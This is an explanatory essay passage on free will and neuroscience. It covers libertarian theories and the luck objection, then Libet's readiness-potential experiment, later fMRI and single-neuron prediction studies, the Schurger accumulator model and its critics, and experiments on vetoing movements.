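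Braun's best example is the organ sharks use to sense electric fields. The voltage in its cells rises and falls in a steady rhythm, and each peak comes so close to the firing threshold that noise determines whether the cell fires. The gaps between impulses therefore cluster around whole multiples of the rhythm's period. Since sharks use these cells to find prey, the noise probably affects their behavior. Braun thinks the release of chemical signals at synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, is probably a major source of randomness in the human brain, but it is hard to separate from the many other influences on a cell. He proposes that noise keeps the brain flexible enough to explore alternatives before a free decision. This is plausible, but it goes well beyond the evidence from sharks.

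Noise in the brain would not refute determinism. Braun attributes the randomness of the channels to heat, the constant jostling of molecules, and says quantum mechanics is not needed to explain it. But jostling molecules could follow deterministic laws and still seem random to anyone unable to track them all. To show that a decision was undetermined, someone would have to trace it to an undetermined event, and nobody has done this for an ordinary human choice.

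Chaos does not make more than one choice possible from the same prior causes. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they produce very different outcomes, so nobody can predict its behavior far ahead. But if the system is deterministic, each exact starting state still has only one future. Chaos could magnify an undetermined quantum event until it affected a decision, but the indeterminism would then come from the quantum event.

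### Would an undetermined choice be any freer?

Robert Kane, a libertarian about free will, thinks it requires indeterminism only in certain choices, which he calls self-forming actions. In his best-known example, a businesswoman hurrying to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She is torn between stopping to help and going on for the sake of her career. Kane supposes that this conflict stirs up activity in her brain that makes the outcome undetermined. Her later choices can be free even if her character determines them, as long as she helped form that character through choices like this one. On his view, Luther could therefore have been acting freely when he said that he could do no other.

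Kane uses an example to answer the objection that the businesswoman's decision would be mere chance. A man swings his arm at a glass table to break it, but undetermined events in his nerves could make him fail. If the table breaks, he cannot excuse himself by saying that chance broke it, because he succeeded in what he was trying to do. Kane thinks the businesswoman is trying to make both choices at once, so whichever she makes, she also succeeds in something she was trying to do for her own reasons.

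In *Free Agents* (2023), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell argues that physical events at the smallest scale do not fully determine what happens, which allows an organism to determine some of it. Evolution and learning have organised the brain so that patterns of activity represent goals and reasons and help determine what the organism does. In his view, random activity can produce new options, but the person chooses among them according to her reasons.

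The usual objection to both theories is that they turn free choice into luck. Van Inwagen, although a libertarian himself, illustrated it by imagining that God returned the world a thousand times to exactly its state just before the student decided, and let events take their course. If her choice was undetermined, she might choose medicine in about half the replays and history in the others. Her character, thoughts and reasons are the same in every replay until she decides. Nothing about her explains the difference, so it seems a matter of luck that she actually chose medicine.

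Libertarians can reply that her choice still has an explanation. She chose medicine because she likes biology, and in the replays where she chose history, it was because she loved the archives. Her reasons explain each choice, even though they do not explain why she made that one *rather than* the other. This is a good answer to the claim that an undetermined choice must be like a twitch, but it gives her no more control over which set of reasons she acts on. Kane's double effort has the same weakness, because the businesswoman does not control which of her two attempts succeeds.

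Mitchell can say that chance only suggests the options. If a person's reasons then determine which one she selects, the luck lies in which thoughts occurred to her. If they don't, her selection could also differ when God replays the moment. Libertarians who count the person herself as a cause still have to explain how the same person, with the same powers and reasons, causes one choice in some replays and the other in the rest.

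The luck objection therefore shows that indeterminism would give a person no more control over her choices, even though her feeling that more than one option is open would then be true. It does not rule out that undetermined choices can be her own.

Paul Verschure, a psychobiologist at Miguel Hernández University in Spain, also thinks that randomness cannot make anyone free. In *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (2026), he proposes treating free will as a form of control that evolved in animals that had to deal with others' hidden intentions. RUVID's *Un nuevo método permite medir el libre albedrío de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) explains the six capacities with the example of someone who finds a lost wallet while running to work.

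| Capacity | What the finder does |
|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Imagines the owner discovering the loss |
| Endogenous drive | Weighs her own needs, such as getting to work on time |
| Leeway | Thinks of options, such as looking for the owner, going to the police or posting a notice |
| Normative self-governance | Works out what others expect of her and holds back accordingly |
| Diachronic integrity | Acts in keeping with the values she has long held |
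| Experiential ownership | Experiences the decision as her own |

People can have each capacity to a greater or lesser degree, and Verschure proposes tests to measure them in humans, animals and AI systems. Such tests could help distinguish a considered choice from a reflex, but they would not settle the dispute about determinism. In Verschure's model, the finder generates her options deterministically from her own history and needs. A hard determinist could agree that she fully has all six capacities and still say that the past and the laws of nature left her only one choice. Verschure writes that understanding this kind of control dissolves the conflict between determinism and libertarian freedom, but also that he does not aim to settle the metaphysics of free will. The second, more modest statement fits his argument better, since he does not refute either premise of the consequence argument.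 In practice his position is close to compatibilism, although he thinks his theory makes compatibilism unnecessary.

Hard incompatibilists think that people lack the control needed to deserve praise or blame, whether or not determinism is true. If they are right, the student would not deserve either for her choice even if physicists discovered that it was undetermined. This view does not make choosing pointless. *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will* (Carroll, 2026) introduces the views of Caruso, who denies that anyone has free will but favours making good choices.

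Most philosophers do not think that free will is impossible. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, the most recent survey of the profession, Bourget and Chalmers asked English-speaking philosophers around the world a hundred questions. Of the 1,758 who answered the one on free will, 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19% libertarianism and 11% the view that there is no free will. About 5% were undecided. Libertarians hold that determinism would rule out free will, and most of those who deny free will agree, so compatibilists outnumber their opponents on that point by about two to one. The question did not cover whether choices are as open as they feel.

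## What did Libet's experiment and its successors find?

Whether the student could have chosen history depends partly on whether determinism is true. Her experience also includes initiation, the sense that her conscious decision starts the act. Whether that sense is accurate does not depend on determinism, since a conscious decision could start an act in a deterministic world and could come too late to do so in an indeterministic one. Experimenters can investigate initiation by timing. If the brain begins an act before the person is conscious of deciding on it, the conscious decision did not begin it. In the early 1980s Benjamin Libet, a physiologist in San Francisco, tried to time both events for a simple act, a flick of the wrist.

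### Recording a readiness potential

Libet used a signal that the neurologist Hans Helmut Kornhuber and his doctoral student Lüder Deecke had discovered in Freiburg in 1964. Most of their colleagues studied how the brain responds to stimuli, but Kornhuber and Deecke wanted to know what it does before a person moves voluntarily. However, they could not know in advance when the person would move.

They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The signal is only 10 to 15 millionths of a volt, and *From Freedom From to Freedom To* points out that it hardly shows in the recording of a single movement. They therefore taped the EEG together with the electrical activity of the muscle, so that a computer could average the recordings of many movements. Deecke recalls in *Experiments Into Readiness for Action* that they turned the reels round and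 played the tape backwards. Each movement then came before the brain activity that had led up to it, and the computer could use the movement to line up the recordings.

At any given moment before a movement, unrelated brain activity raises the voltage in some recordings and lowers it in others. Averaging 100 recordings shrinks this noise to about a tenth and leaves any signal that regularly precedes the movement. Kornhuber and Deecke found a slow rise in negative voltage that began more than a second before the finger moved, and called it the *Bereitschaftspotential*, or readiness potential (RP). No RP appeared when the experimenter moved the person's finger by pulling a string.

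A readiness potential (RP) is an average over many movements, so it does not show when the voltage began to rise before any particular one. It also leaves out every stretch of recording that did not end in a movement.

### A session in Libet's laboratory

In *Time of conscious intention to act in relation to onset of cerebral activity*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) studied six college students but based their results on five, because one student's recordings were too poor.

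In Libet's experiment, a participant sat facing a screen with electrodes on her scalp and right forearm. At a tone, she relaxed and fixed her eyes on the centre of the screen. A spot of light then circled near the edge like the second hand of a clock, but completed each turn in 2.56 seconds. After one full turn, she could flick her fingers or wrist whenever she felt like it. In most sessions, the researchers also told her "to let the urge to act appear on its own", without planning when to move. If she blinked, she had to wait for another full turn, so that the need to blink would not prompt the movement.

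The participant had to remember where the spot was when she first became aware of wanting to move. The spot kept moving after she did, so its final position did not reveal the answer. A few seconds later she reported the remembered position. In some sessions she instead said whether that position came before or after the place where the spot had stopped, and the two methods gave similar times. After 40 movements, the researchers averaged the EEG into one readiness potential (RP) and her reports into one W time, which is when a participant reports having first been aware of the urge or intention to move.

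To find out how well people could do this, Libet and his colleagues ran other series in which they gave a weak pulse to the back of the participant's hand at unpredictable moments. Participants reported where the spot was when they felt the pulse. The researchers knew when each pulse came, and on average participants placed it 47 milliseconds (ms) too early, though one tended to place it too late. If participants misplaced their urges by the same amount, the urges came about 50 ms later than they said, so the delay after the start of the RP was longer. People can therefore time a touch fairly well with the clock, but nobody could check their reports of an urge in the same way.

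After each series, the researchers also asked participants whether any movement had surprised them by coming without an urge. In three series, participants said that some had, usually only a few of the 40. Libet and colleagues took this as a sign that people were not reporting urges just because the instructions mentioned them. If the reports are right, this kind of movement can also start without a felt urge. But the participants might have had a brief urge and forgotten it.

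### What came first

Participants sometimes said they had planned a movement, even if only a second or so ahead. The researchers separated series that included any such movements from series in which all 40 movements had seemed spontaneous. They also set apart five spontaneous series in which the main rise in voltage came unusually late.

| Type of series | Number of series | Start of RP before movement | W before movement | Average time from RP to W |
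|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some movements planned | 12 | 1,025 ms | 233 ms | about 800 ms |
| All spontaneous | 20 | 535 ms | 192 ms | about 350 ms |
| All spontaneous, late RP | 5 | 270 ms | 183 ms | 87 ms |

In a typical spontaneous series, the averaged voltage began to rise a little over half a second before the muscle became active. Participants noticed the urge to move about a third of a second after that rise began, or about a fifth of a second before the muscle became active. In separate series, they reported when they had actually moved, and on average they placed the movement nearly a tenth of a second *before* the muscle became active. Libet and his colleagues suggested that people may be aware of the brain's command to the muscle rather than of the movement itself.

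The RP began before the average W time in all 37 series. The gap was at least about 150 ms in the 20 typical spontaneous series, but under 20 ms in two of the five late series. Those recordings contained weaker activity before the main rise, however, and when this activity was included, the average gap for the five series was 334 ms. The order of events is therefore better established than the usually quoted gap of 350 ms.

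### From an early signal to an illusion

Libet and his colleagues concluded that "cerebral initiation of a spontaneous, freely voluntary act can begin unconsciously". They wrote that the brain decides to initiate the act, or at least *prepares* to, which is a much weaker claim. They thought the result probably extended to other spontaneous acts, but didn't think it ruled out conscious control. A person might still cancel the movement after noticing the urge (the "veto"), and acts that follow conscious deliberation might begin consciously.

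Other writers went further. *Free Will and Neuroscience*, describing later experiments of the same kind, says that an unconscious process has already "decided" while the person thinks the decision is still hers to make. Deecke complains that people now use Libet's experiment as the main argument that humans are completely unfree, a position he calls untenable. Some even attribute the conclusion to Libet. *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process in left- and right-handers obtained via current source density*, for instance, says that his results led him to suggest that free will is an illusion. Closer To Truth's *Libet's Mind Time* calls the experiments iconic evidence for determinists but notes that Libet himself rejected that inference.

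The argument for an illusion is simple. Causes come before their effects, and the brain starts the act before the conscious intention appears, so the intention does not start the act, although it seems to. To get from the wrist movements to this conclusion about choices in general, one has to assume that:

1. the start of the RP is a decision to move;
2. W is the time at which the conscious intention arises;
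3. flicking a wrist for no reason is a fair example of how people choose.

The readiness potential (RP) may not be a decision. Kornhuber and Deecke (1990), in *Readiness for Movement*, called it the sign of "planning, preparation, and initiation", but someone can prepare to act without having decided to act. In accumulator models, inputs and noise add up until they cross a threshold that triggers an act, so the early part of the RP's rise need not be a decision.

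W may be wrong because people misjudge when an urge began, but it may also be the time of the wrong intention. Deecke points out that participants had already decided to make the movements when they agreed to the experimenter's instructions. *The performance of mind* similarly argues that the conscious intention to move came before the RP, and that people became aware late only of the exact timing. Someone who thinks choice is an illusion can answer that agreeing to move at some point does not explain why the wrist moved at one moment rather than another. That is right, but the participant had already consciously settled what to do, with which hand and roughly when, which left only the exact moment within the next few seconds to be determined unconsciously.

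The participants had no reason to move their wrists at one moment rather than another, and the researchers had asked them not to think about it, whereas the student had spent weeks comparing two degrees. Libet chose such a trivial act because it seemed to exclude outside influences and so to be an ideal example of a free act. Someone who thinks freedom means acting for reasons would call it a poor example.

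Even if all three assumptions are true, the experiment shows only that initiation is an illusion. It is not evidence for determinism, because an unconscious brain process could make a movement likely without making it inevitable.

### Predicting left or right

Libet's participants chose when to move but not what to do. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* argues that his experiment does not rule out the possibility that the readiness potential might help to make a decision happen without affecting which option the person picks. Testing this would require giving participants at least two options.

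*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass et al., 2008) reports an experiment in which participants lay in a scanner and watched letters that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a button with either their left or right index finger, then indicated which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They took about 22 seconds on average to press, and usually reported deciding within the last second before the press.

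The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They trained a computer program to recognise the patterns that accompanied left and right presses, then checked how often it correctly predicted which button a person would choose. People pressed the two buttons equally often, so guessing would be right half the time. Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, predicted the choice better than chance 7 seconds before the reported decision. Blood oxygen responds slowly, so the activity may have begun up to 10 seconds before. People are very unlikely to misreport the time of a decision by that much, so this result is harder to dismiss than Libet's gap of a third of a second.

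*Timing and awareness of movement decisions* puts the accuracy of these early predictions at 55 to 60%, although Soon and colleagues write that the region encoded the choice "with high accuracy". Bode, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner and reached at most 57% (*Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, 2011). In a further experiment, Soon's group had people choose whether to add or subtract two numbers, and predicted the choice with 60% accuracy up to 4 seconds ahead.

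A program can be right in 60 trials out of 100 whether the brain had "already decided" in all of them, some of them or none. The early activity might settle the choice every time, but the scanner might pick it up poorly. The activity might settle the choice in only 20 trials and be irrelevant in the other 80, of which the program would get 40 right by guessing. Or it might never settle the choice but bias it slightly, so that the person presses the favoured button 60 times and the other one 40 times.

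A bias would not be surprising, since the participants had no reason to prefer either button and something had to break the tie. A researcher who knew only that the student's parents were doctors could probably also predict her degree better than chance, but that would not mean she had already chosen it. Hard determinists can reply that a perfect scanner might predict every choice, but 60% accuracy is not evidence that it would.

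Some of the accuracy may come from people's earlier choices rather than the upcoming decision. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, suspect that the program in the arithmetic experiment picked up traces of those earlier choices. If someone switches buttons 60% of the time, her last press alone predicts the next one with 60% accuracy. Soon and colleagues say they ruled out such carry-over in the button experiment, but Lages and colleagues think that experiment has similar problems.

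Rusconi and Valleriani (2016) raise another difficulty in *Predict or classify*. They simulated random decisions between two equal options, in which nothing in the signal could predict the outcome. When they lined the trials up at the moment of decision, as experimenters do, a standard program could still classify them better than chance using the signal from long before that moment. Sorting slowly changing signals by their outcome can therefore make their earlier stages look different, even if nobody could have predicted the outcome at the time.

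In a control experiment, Soon and colleagues told people when to choose between the buttons, so that they chose consciously at a known time. The frontopolar cortex carried information about the choice while they were making it, so activity there does not by itself show that a decision is unconscious.

In a press release published by idw, a German science news service, John-Dylan Haynes and his fellow researchers warned that they did not yet know where the brain makes the final decision or whether a person can still reverse a decision the brain has prepared. Why Evolution Is True's *The “free will” experiment* (2010) quotes Haynes as saying that he could not rule out that free will steps in at a late stage, but did not find this plausible. He also said that decisions such as which house to buy are hard to study in a scanner.

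### Recording single neurons

EEG and fMRI measure the combined activity of very large numbers of cells. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex Predicts Volition*, could record much smaller groups of neurons, and often single ones, because their twelve participants were epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in their brains to find where their seizures began. The patients watched a clock like Libet's, pressed a key when they felt the urge, and then moved the clock hand back to its position when the urge began. On average, they placed W, the reported time of the urge, 193 ms before the key press.

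Of 760 recordings from the inner side of the frontal lobes, 17% showed a change in firing rate in the last 400 ms before W. One neuron, which normally fired about four times a second, began to speed up about 700 ms before W and reached twelve times a second. Other neurons slowed down. This is good evidence that the activity before W is not just a product of averaging scalp signals.

The researchers then trained a program to tell whether a short piece of recording came from a given time before W or from a baseline period more than two seconds before W. Guessing would again be right half the time. With 256 neurons from the supplementary motor area, a region that helps to prepare movements, the program was right more than 80% of the time half a second before W. No patient had that many electrodes, so the researchers had combined neurons from different people as if they came from one brain. With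 37 neurons recorded together in one patient, the program was right 73% of the time.

These figures are much higher than those from fMRI, but the task was easier. The program only had to detect that the activity had changed since the baseline, not predict which of two things a person would choose. All the recordings also ended in a key press, so they can't be used to work out how often the same change fades without one.

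In a more demanding test, the program scanned each recording to estimate the moment of W. It produced an estimate in 98% of trials, on average 152 ms before the time the patient had reported, but the estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 370 ms. Three patients also chose which hand to use, and the program predicted their choice well above chance, though from a small sample of neurons.

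Fried and colleagues leave open whether the changes in firing cause the experience of deciding. They suggest that the feeling of will arises when the combined activity of these neurons crosses a threshold. If so, the activity before W might be a decision still forming, and people might become conscious of the decision about when it is complete.

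## Is the readiness potential a decision the brain has already made?

Libet's argument requires the brain to decide at about the time the readiness potential (RP) begins. If the brain decides later, close to when people report an urge to move, his results no longer put the decision before the awareness of it. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) argued for a late decision in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*. They suggested that when people have no reason to move at one moment rather than another, random fluctuations in brain activity largely determine when they move. Averaging the recordings backwards from the movement then makes these fluctuations look like a steady build-up.

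### How the accumulator model works

Researchers had long used accumulator models to explain how people judge what they see. In these models, a driver who sees a shape in fog takes in a little evidence at each instant about whether it is a car, some of it misleading, and brakes when the total reaches a threshold. Participants in Libet's task have no evidence to collect, because the experimenters want them to move for no particular reason. Schurger and colleagues therefore kept the threshold but replaced the evidence with a different input.

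In their model, a constant input represents the mild pressure to move before long that comes with taking part in the experiment. Noise in the brain raises or lowers the total at random. A leak removes a fixed proportion of the total at every step, so that old inputs gradually stop counting. When the total crosses the threshold, the movement follows about 150 milliseconds (ms) later. A computer simulates all this in very short steps, and in each step the total changes by

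Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

- x is the total so far, which starts at 0, and Δx is its change in one step.
- Δt is the length of a step, 0.001 seconds.
- I is the constant input, 0.11.
- k is the strength of the leak, 0.5. Because k multiplies x, a larger total leaks faster.
- ξ is a random number, which the computer draws afresh at each step from a bell curve centred on 0.
- c sets the size of the noise, 0.1.

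The formula multiplies the noise by the square root of Δt because random kicks up and down partly cancel. In one second, the constant input adds 0.11, and the thousand kicks of noise typically change the total by about 0.1 in either direction. If the formula multiplied the noise by Δt itself, the kicks would change the total by only about 0.003, and the total would practically never reach the threshold of 0.298.

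Here are two steps from the start of a trial and two from its end, with made-up values for the random number:

| Step | Total before | Constant input | Leak | ξ | Noise | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | +0.00011 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.00316 | 0.00327 |
| Second | 0.00327 | +0.00011 | −0.000002 | −0.5 | −0.00158 | 0.00180 |
| Last but one | 0.29500 | +0.00011 | −0.00015 | 0.8 | +0.00253 | 0.29749 |
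| Last | 0.29749 | +0.00011 | −0.00015 | 0.5 | +0.00158 | 0.29903 |

In a single step the noise is usually much larger than the constant input. But the constant input always pushes the same way, so it raises the total until the leak cancels the input at 0.22 (because 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11). Without noise the total would level off there, about three quarters of the way to the threshold, and the participant would never move. The noise typically carries the total about 0.1 above or below this level, so the total eventually crosses the threshold.

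### Why the average rises before anyone decides

A simpler case shows where the ramp comes from. Suppose a counter starts at zero, goes up by one for heads and down by one for tails, and stops when it first reaches ten. It must be at nine one toss before the end and at eight two tosses before. Earlier than that, its value varies between runs, but the average is lower the further back we look. If we line up a thousand runs by their last toss and average them, we get a smooth climb towards ten. Yet the coin was fair throughout, and nothing at the start of the climb determined when the counter would reach ten.

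The total in the model also changes only a little from one step to the next, so it must have been fairly high just before it crossed the threshold. Averaging many simulated trials, aligned at the crossing, therefore produces a curve that rises slowly and then more steeply over the last few seconds, as the RP does. In other trials, or earlier in the same trial, the total may rise in the same way and then fall, but those rises never enter the average because no movement follows them.

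Schurger and colleagues reserve the word "decision" for the moment when neural activity crosses the threshold for movement. Their example is someone reading a newspaper with a cup of coffee within reach. She will take a sip sooner or later, but random fluctuations may explain why she reaches for the cup now rather than half a second later. It would be odd to say that her brain had decided on the sip two seconds earlier, because the activity could still have died away at that point.

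A late decision would also make people's reports more credible. In this experiment, W, the reported time of the urge, was on average 152 ms before the button press, which is about when the crossing occurs in the model. People can time a touch fairly well with Libet's clock, so it was puzzling that they should misjudge the time of their own decisions by a third of a second. If they decide at the crossing, their error may be small.

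### How well the model fits

Schurger and colleagues had 16 people repeat Libet's task with a thumb press instead of a wrist movement. They chose the values of the constant input, the leak and the threshold that best reproduced how long people waited before pressing. They then used the same values to calculate the model's average rise before crossing the threshold, and compared it with the RP of the 14 participants who showed one. From 3 seconds to 150 ms before the press, the model accounted for 96% of the variation in the averaged voltage (r² = 0.96). Because they had not tuned the values to the voltage, the match is better evidence than a good fit usually is. Still, the RP is a smooth, simple curve, and other models might produce one like it.

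In a second experiment, called *Libetus interruptus*, participants did the same task but sometimes heard a click at a random moment and had to press as fast as they could. If brain activity constantly drifts towards and away from the threshold, people should respond fastest when the click comes while activity is close to it. In the half second before the click, the voltage was more negative before the fastest third of responses than before the slowest third. Thirteen participants' brains thus showed something like an RP before a click they could not have anticipated.

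The researchers asked participants to say "coincidence" if they were already about to press when they heard the click, and excluded those trials, about 4% of the total. The fast responses also did not come later in the wait, as they would have if people had grown readier to move as time passed. Schurger and colleagues nevertheless wrote that they had shown only that the RP *could* reflect spontaneous activity, not that it does.

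Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, made the model's noise more realistic. In the original model, each random fluctuation was independent of the one before, but real brain activity has slow fluctuations as well as fast ones. Using the revised model, he predicted that when people had waited longer to press, they would report feeling the urge earlier before the press. A new analysis of the same participants' data confirmed this.

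### Is noise really what makes people move?

In *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) object that nobody has observed the noise itself. Schurger and colleagues inferred it from averages and did not trace it in single trials. Bogler and colleagues show that a model without any noise during the wait can explain the data about as well. In this "ballistic" model, chance sets a starting level and a speed only at the beginning of each trial, and the total then rises in a straight line. If the threshold is 6,000, a total that starts at 2,000 crosses it after 4,000 steps when it rises by 1 per step, and after 2,000 steps when it rises by 2 per step.

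The ballistic model yields similar waiting times and a similar RP. It also explains the clicks, because a total that has already risen most of the way needs only a small increase to reach the threshold. If the model is correct, something fixes the time of the movement several seconds before the person feels an urge, which would give illusionists a new argument. But it would not make the start of the RP a decision. In the ballistic model, the timing is already settled when the trial starts, so nothing special happens when the averaged curve begins to rise. Participants in Schurger's experiment also started each trial themselves, by pressing a button.

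Bogler and colleagues also calculated how much each input contributes in the original model. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the constant input had added an average of 0.7 by the time the total crossed the threshold, and the noise had added an average of zero. The leak had removed the difference between 0.7 and the threshold. They compare the constant input to a strong person who leans on a stuck door, and the noise to a weak one who rattles it until it gives way. Schurger and colleagues were therefore wrong to describe the accumulator as "fed solely with internal physiological noise". They were also misleading when they described the process as first moving close to the threshold and then waiting there, because more than half of the simulated trials cross within five seconds, while the constant input is still raising the total. In Schurger's revised model, the constant input could carry the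 total over the threshold without any noise.

These corrections do little to support Libet's interpretation. In the model, the constant input explains why a participant moves at all, and the noise explains why she waits four seconds in one trial and twelve in the next. Schurger and colleagues took the constant input to come from the demands of the task, which the participant had knowingly accepted. Bogler and colleagues suggest that it might instead be a gradually building intention to move, and leave open whether the decision would then be early or late.

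Animal studies have not settled the question. In one, rats could wait for a large reward or give up and take a small one. Schurger interpreted the results as evidence of an accumulator, because some neurons fired steadily at a rate related to the length of the wait while others ramped up to a fixed level just before the rat gave up. Bogler and colleagues reply that the neurons that predicted the length of the wait did so mostly around or even before its start, which fits an early decision better. *A brain-wide, trial- and time-dependent deterministic drive for self-initiated action decisions* reports recordings of single neurons in eight brain areas of mice. Their activity predicted, up to several seconds ahead, when a mouse would act. The researchers attribute this to a drive that starts at a different level and speed in each trial and then accelerates. Noise affected the timing, but the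 drive was enough to trigger the action. If human brains work similarly, the original accumulator model overstates the role of noise. However, such a drive is not yet a decision, because something might interfere before it triggers the action.

### Signs of a consistent preparation

Human EEG recordings also suggest, in one respect, more order than the original model allows. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) gave people a reason to act at a time of their own choosing. Participants waited for a cloud of dots to start drifting left or right, and earned two pence for reporting the direction correctly. Each wait could last up to a minute, and the experiment lasted only an hour. Participants could skip a trial at any time by pressing two keys at once, which earned them one penny. In other blocks, they could skip only when a cross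 on the screen turned red, which it did after similar waits.

The averaged voltage showed the usual ramp before people skipped of their own accord, but not before they skipped on command. The researchers were more interested in how much the recordings differed from one another. Any recordings become more alike as they approach the point at which researchers line them up. But for the 22 participants analyzed, the differences shrank more before their own skips than before skips on command, beginning about a second and a half before the key press. Within single trials, the voltage also became steadier before people's own skips and less steady before skips on command.

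The accumulator model could reproduce this only if the researchers let the noise decrease as the action approached. They therefore suggest that a consistent preparation process reduces the noise before people act of their own accord. This is fairly good evidence that the RP is more than a by-product of averaging random fluctuations. But it isn't evidence of an early decision, because someone losing patience may prepare to skip and still wait a little longer.

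### Can anyone tell from the ramp that a movement is coming?

If the readiness potential (RP) is a decision to move, it should appear before people move and be absent when they don't. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* reports that in about a third of single trials, the voltage before a press shifts in the positive direction, opposite to the RP. Unrelated brain activity could hide an RP in a single trial, so this is only weak evidence that people can move without one. Researchers learn more by comparing recordings that end in a movement with similar ones that don't.

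Jeay-Bizot and colleagues made such a comparison in *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement* (2026), a preprint that the journal eLife published with two reviews. Fifteen people watched a slideshow of nature photographs. In half the trials, they looked at a picture for at least about three seconds and then pressed a button whenever they wanted the next one. In the other half, the picture changed by itself after a delay that the computer based on that person's own viewing times. The researchers trained a program to identify the type of trial from half a second of EEG.

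The averaged voltage began to rise between half a second and just over a second before a button press, depending on how the researchers defined the start of the rise. But the program did little better than guessing until about a tenth of a second before the press. Just after the press, its score reached 0.87, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The researchers then trained the program in the usual way, as Fried and colleagues had done with single neurons, by comparing the last moments before a press with an earlier stretch of the same trials. The program now seemed to detect the coming press more than a second ahead, and it seemed to do the same with simulated noise that contained no sign of a decision. Slowly drifting activity differs more and more from what it was a few seconds earlier, whether or not a movement is coming. Much of the accuracy Fried and colleagues reported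 may therefore come from their method.

Lining recordings up by the movement also misled some researchers into reporting that breathing affects the size of the RP. In *No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase*, Jeay-Bizot, Chishti and colleagues (2026) found that people press buttons slightly more often while breathing out. Since the RP is largest just before a press, the voltage measured during out-breaths looked larger. When the team instead grouped whole trials by the breathing phase in which the press came, the effect disappeared.

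Both reviewers praised the comparison in the slideshow experiment but had doubts about its conclusion. The first pointed out that the conclusion depends on not finding an early difference in only 15 people. The program's success around the press shows that it can detect large differences, but an earlier difference would probably be smaller. Its score also did appear to rise gradually above chance before the last tenth of a second. The program used half a second of data at a time, so its success a tenth of a second before the press might partly depend on activity up to half a second earlier. The second reviewer noted that the two kinds of trial differed in whether people moved as well as in whether they intended to, and that the experiment doesn't make clear how the RP relates to the intention.

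These doubts matter less for Libet's argument than they might seem to. Even under the accumulator model, we would expect a faint early difference, because the total is on average higher in the seconds before it crosses the threshold than at other times. A small early difference would therefore be compatible with a late decision. To support Libet's interpretation, the program would have to detect most upcoming movements at the start of the RP with few false alarms, and it fell far short of that.

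### Vetoing a movement

Libet himself thought that a person could still consciously veto the movement after an RP had begun. In *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999), he calculated that she has about 100 ms to do so. He put the urge, corrected for timing errors, about 150 ms before the muscle becomes active. In the last 50 ms, the motor cortex is already activating nerve cells in the spinal cord, and the rest of the cortex can no longer stop the act.

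Libet's participants sometimes said that they had felt an urge to move and suppressed it. But the computer stored a recording only when the muscle became active, so he had no readiness potentials from those occasions. He did record large ones when participants prepared to move at a time set in advance and then stopped 100 to 200 ms before it. That is weaker evidence, because participants who meant to stop all along may never have decided to move.

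An obvious objection is that a veto has unconscious causes too. Why Evolution Is True's *New paper on “free won’t” and its relevance to “free will”* (2016) argues that deciding not to do something is as much a decision as deciding to do it, and that brain scans might predict either. Libet's own theory strengthens the objection. He thought the brain needs about half a second of activity before a person becomes aware of anything, so for her to be aware of a veto within 100 ms of her urge, her brain must have started working on it before she felt the urge.

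Libet replied that becoming aware of a veto may require earlier brain activity, but that this activity need not determine *what* the person decides. He added that no experiment had ruled this out. No experiment had supported it either, and he had not allowed the same possibility for the urge to move. If unconscious activity before an urge shows that the brain has started the act, unconscious activity before a veto should show that it has started the veto.

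Others, such as Max Velmans, had suggested that a veto could begin unconsciously and still be the person's own free choice. Libet rejected this because we do not hold people responsible for what they do unconsciously, for instance during an epileptic seizure. The comparison is poor, because a person having a seizure is not responding to reasons. Someone who stops herself from shouting an obscenity at her professor, which is Libet's own example, is responding to a reason for keeping quiet, even if her brain began to respond before she knew it.

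Experimenters can measure how late people can still stop, whatever starts the veto. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a 2016 experiment in which Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues had people play a game against a computer. A green light came on, and after about two seconds participants could press a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed before the light turned red. At first it turned red at random. The researchers used the EEG from this phase to train the computer to recognise each person's RP, and the computer then turned the light red when it detected one.

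Even after an RP had begun, people could usually stop themselves from pressing the button if the red light came more than about 200 ms before the movement would have started, but not if it came later. An RP is therefore not a final decision. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* cautions that this "point of no return" probably varies from one movement to the next. Other estimates are similar. *Probing for Intentions* cites an earlier study that put it at 130 ms. *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* found an average of about 250 ms in 12 people, with individual values from 80 to 670 ms. Their RPs in the same task began almost a second and a half before the movement.

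People can sometimes stop a movement after their muscles have begun to contract. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* describes experiments in which people had to hold back a response when a stop signal appeared. In some successful stops, their muscles had already become active, but the activity stayed below a certain level.

These results are strong evidence that the early part of the RP does not commit anyone to moving. They are not evidence for Libet's conscious veto, because a red light, not a change of mind, stopped the participants. If the accumulator model is right, a light that comes early enough may prevent a decision rather than cancel one, because the total has not yet crossed the threshold. Schurger and colleagues compare the process after the crossing to a row of falling dominoes, from which someone quick enough could still remove one near the end.

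### A late decision still has earlier causes

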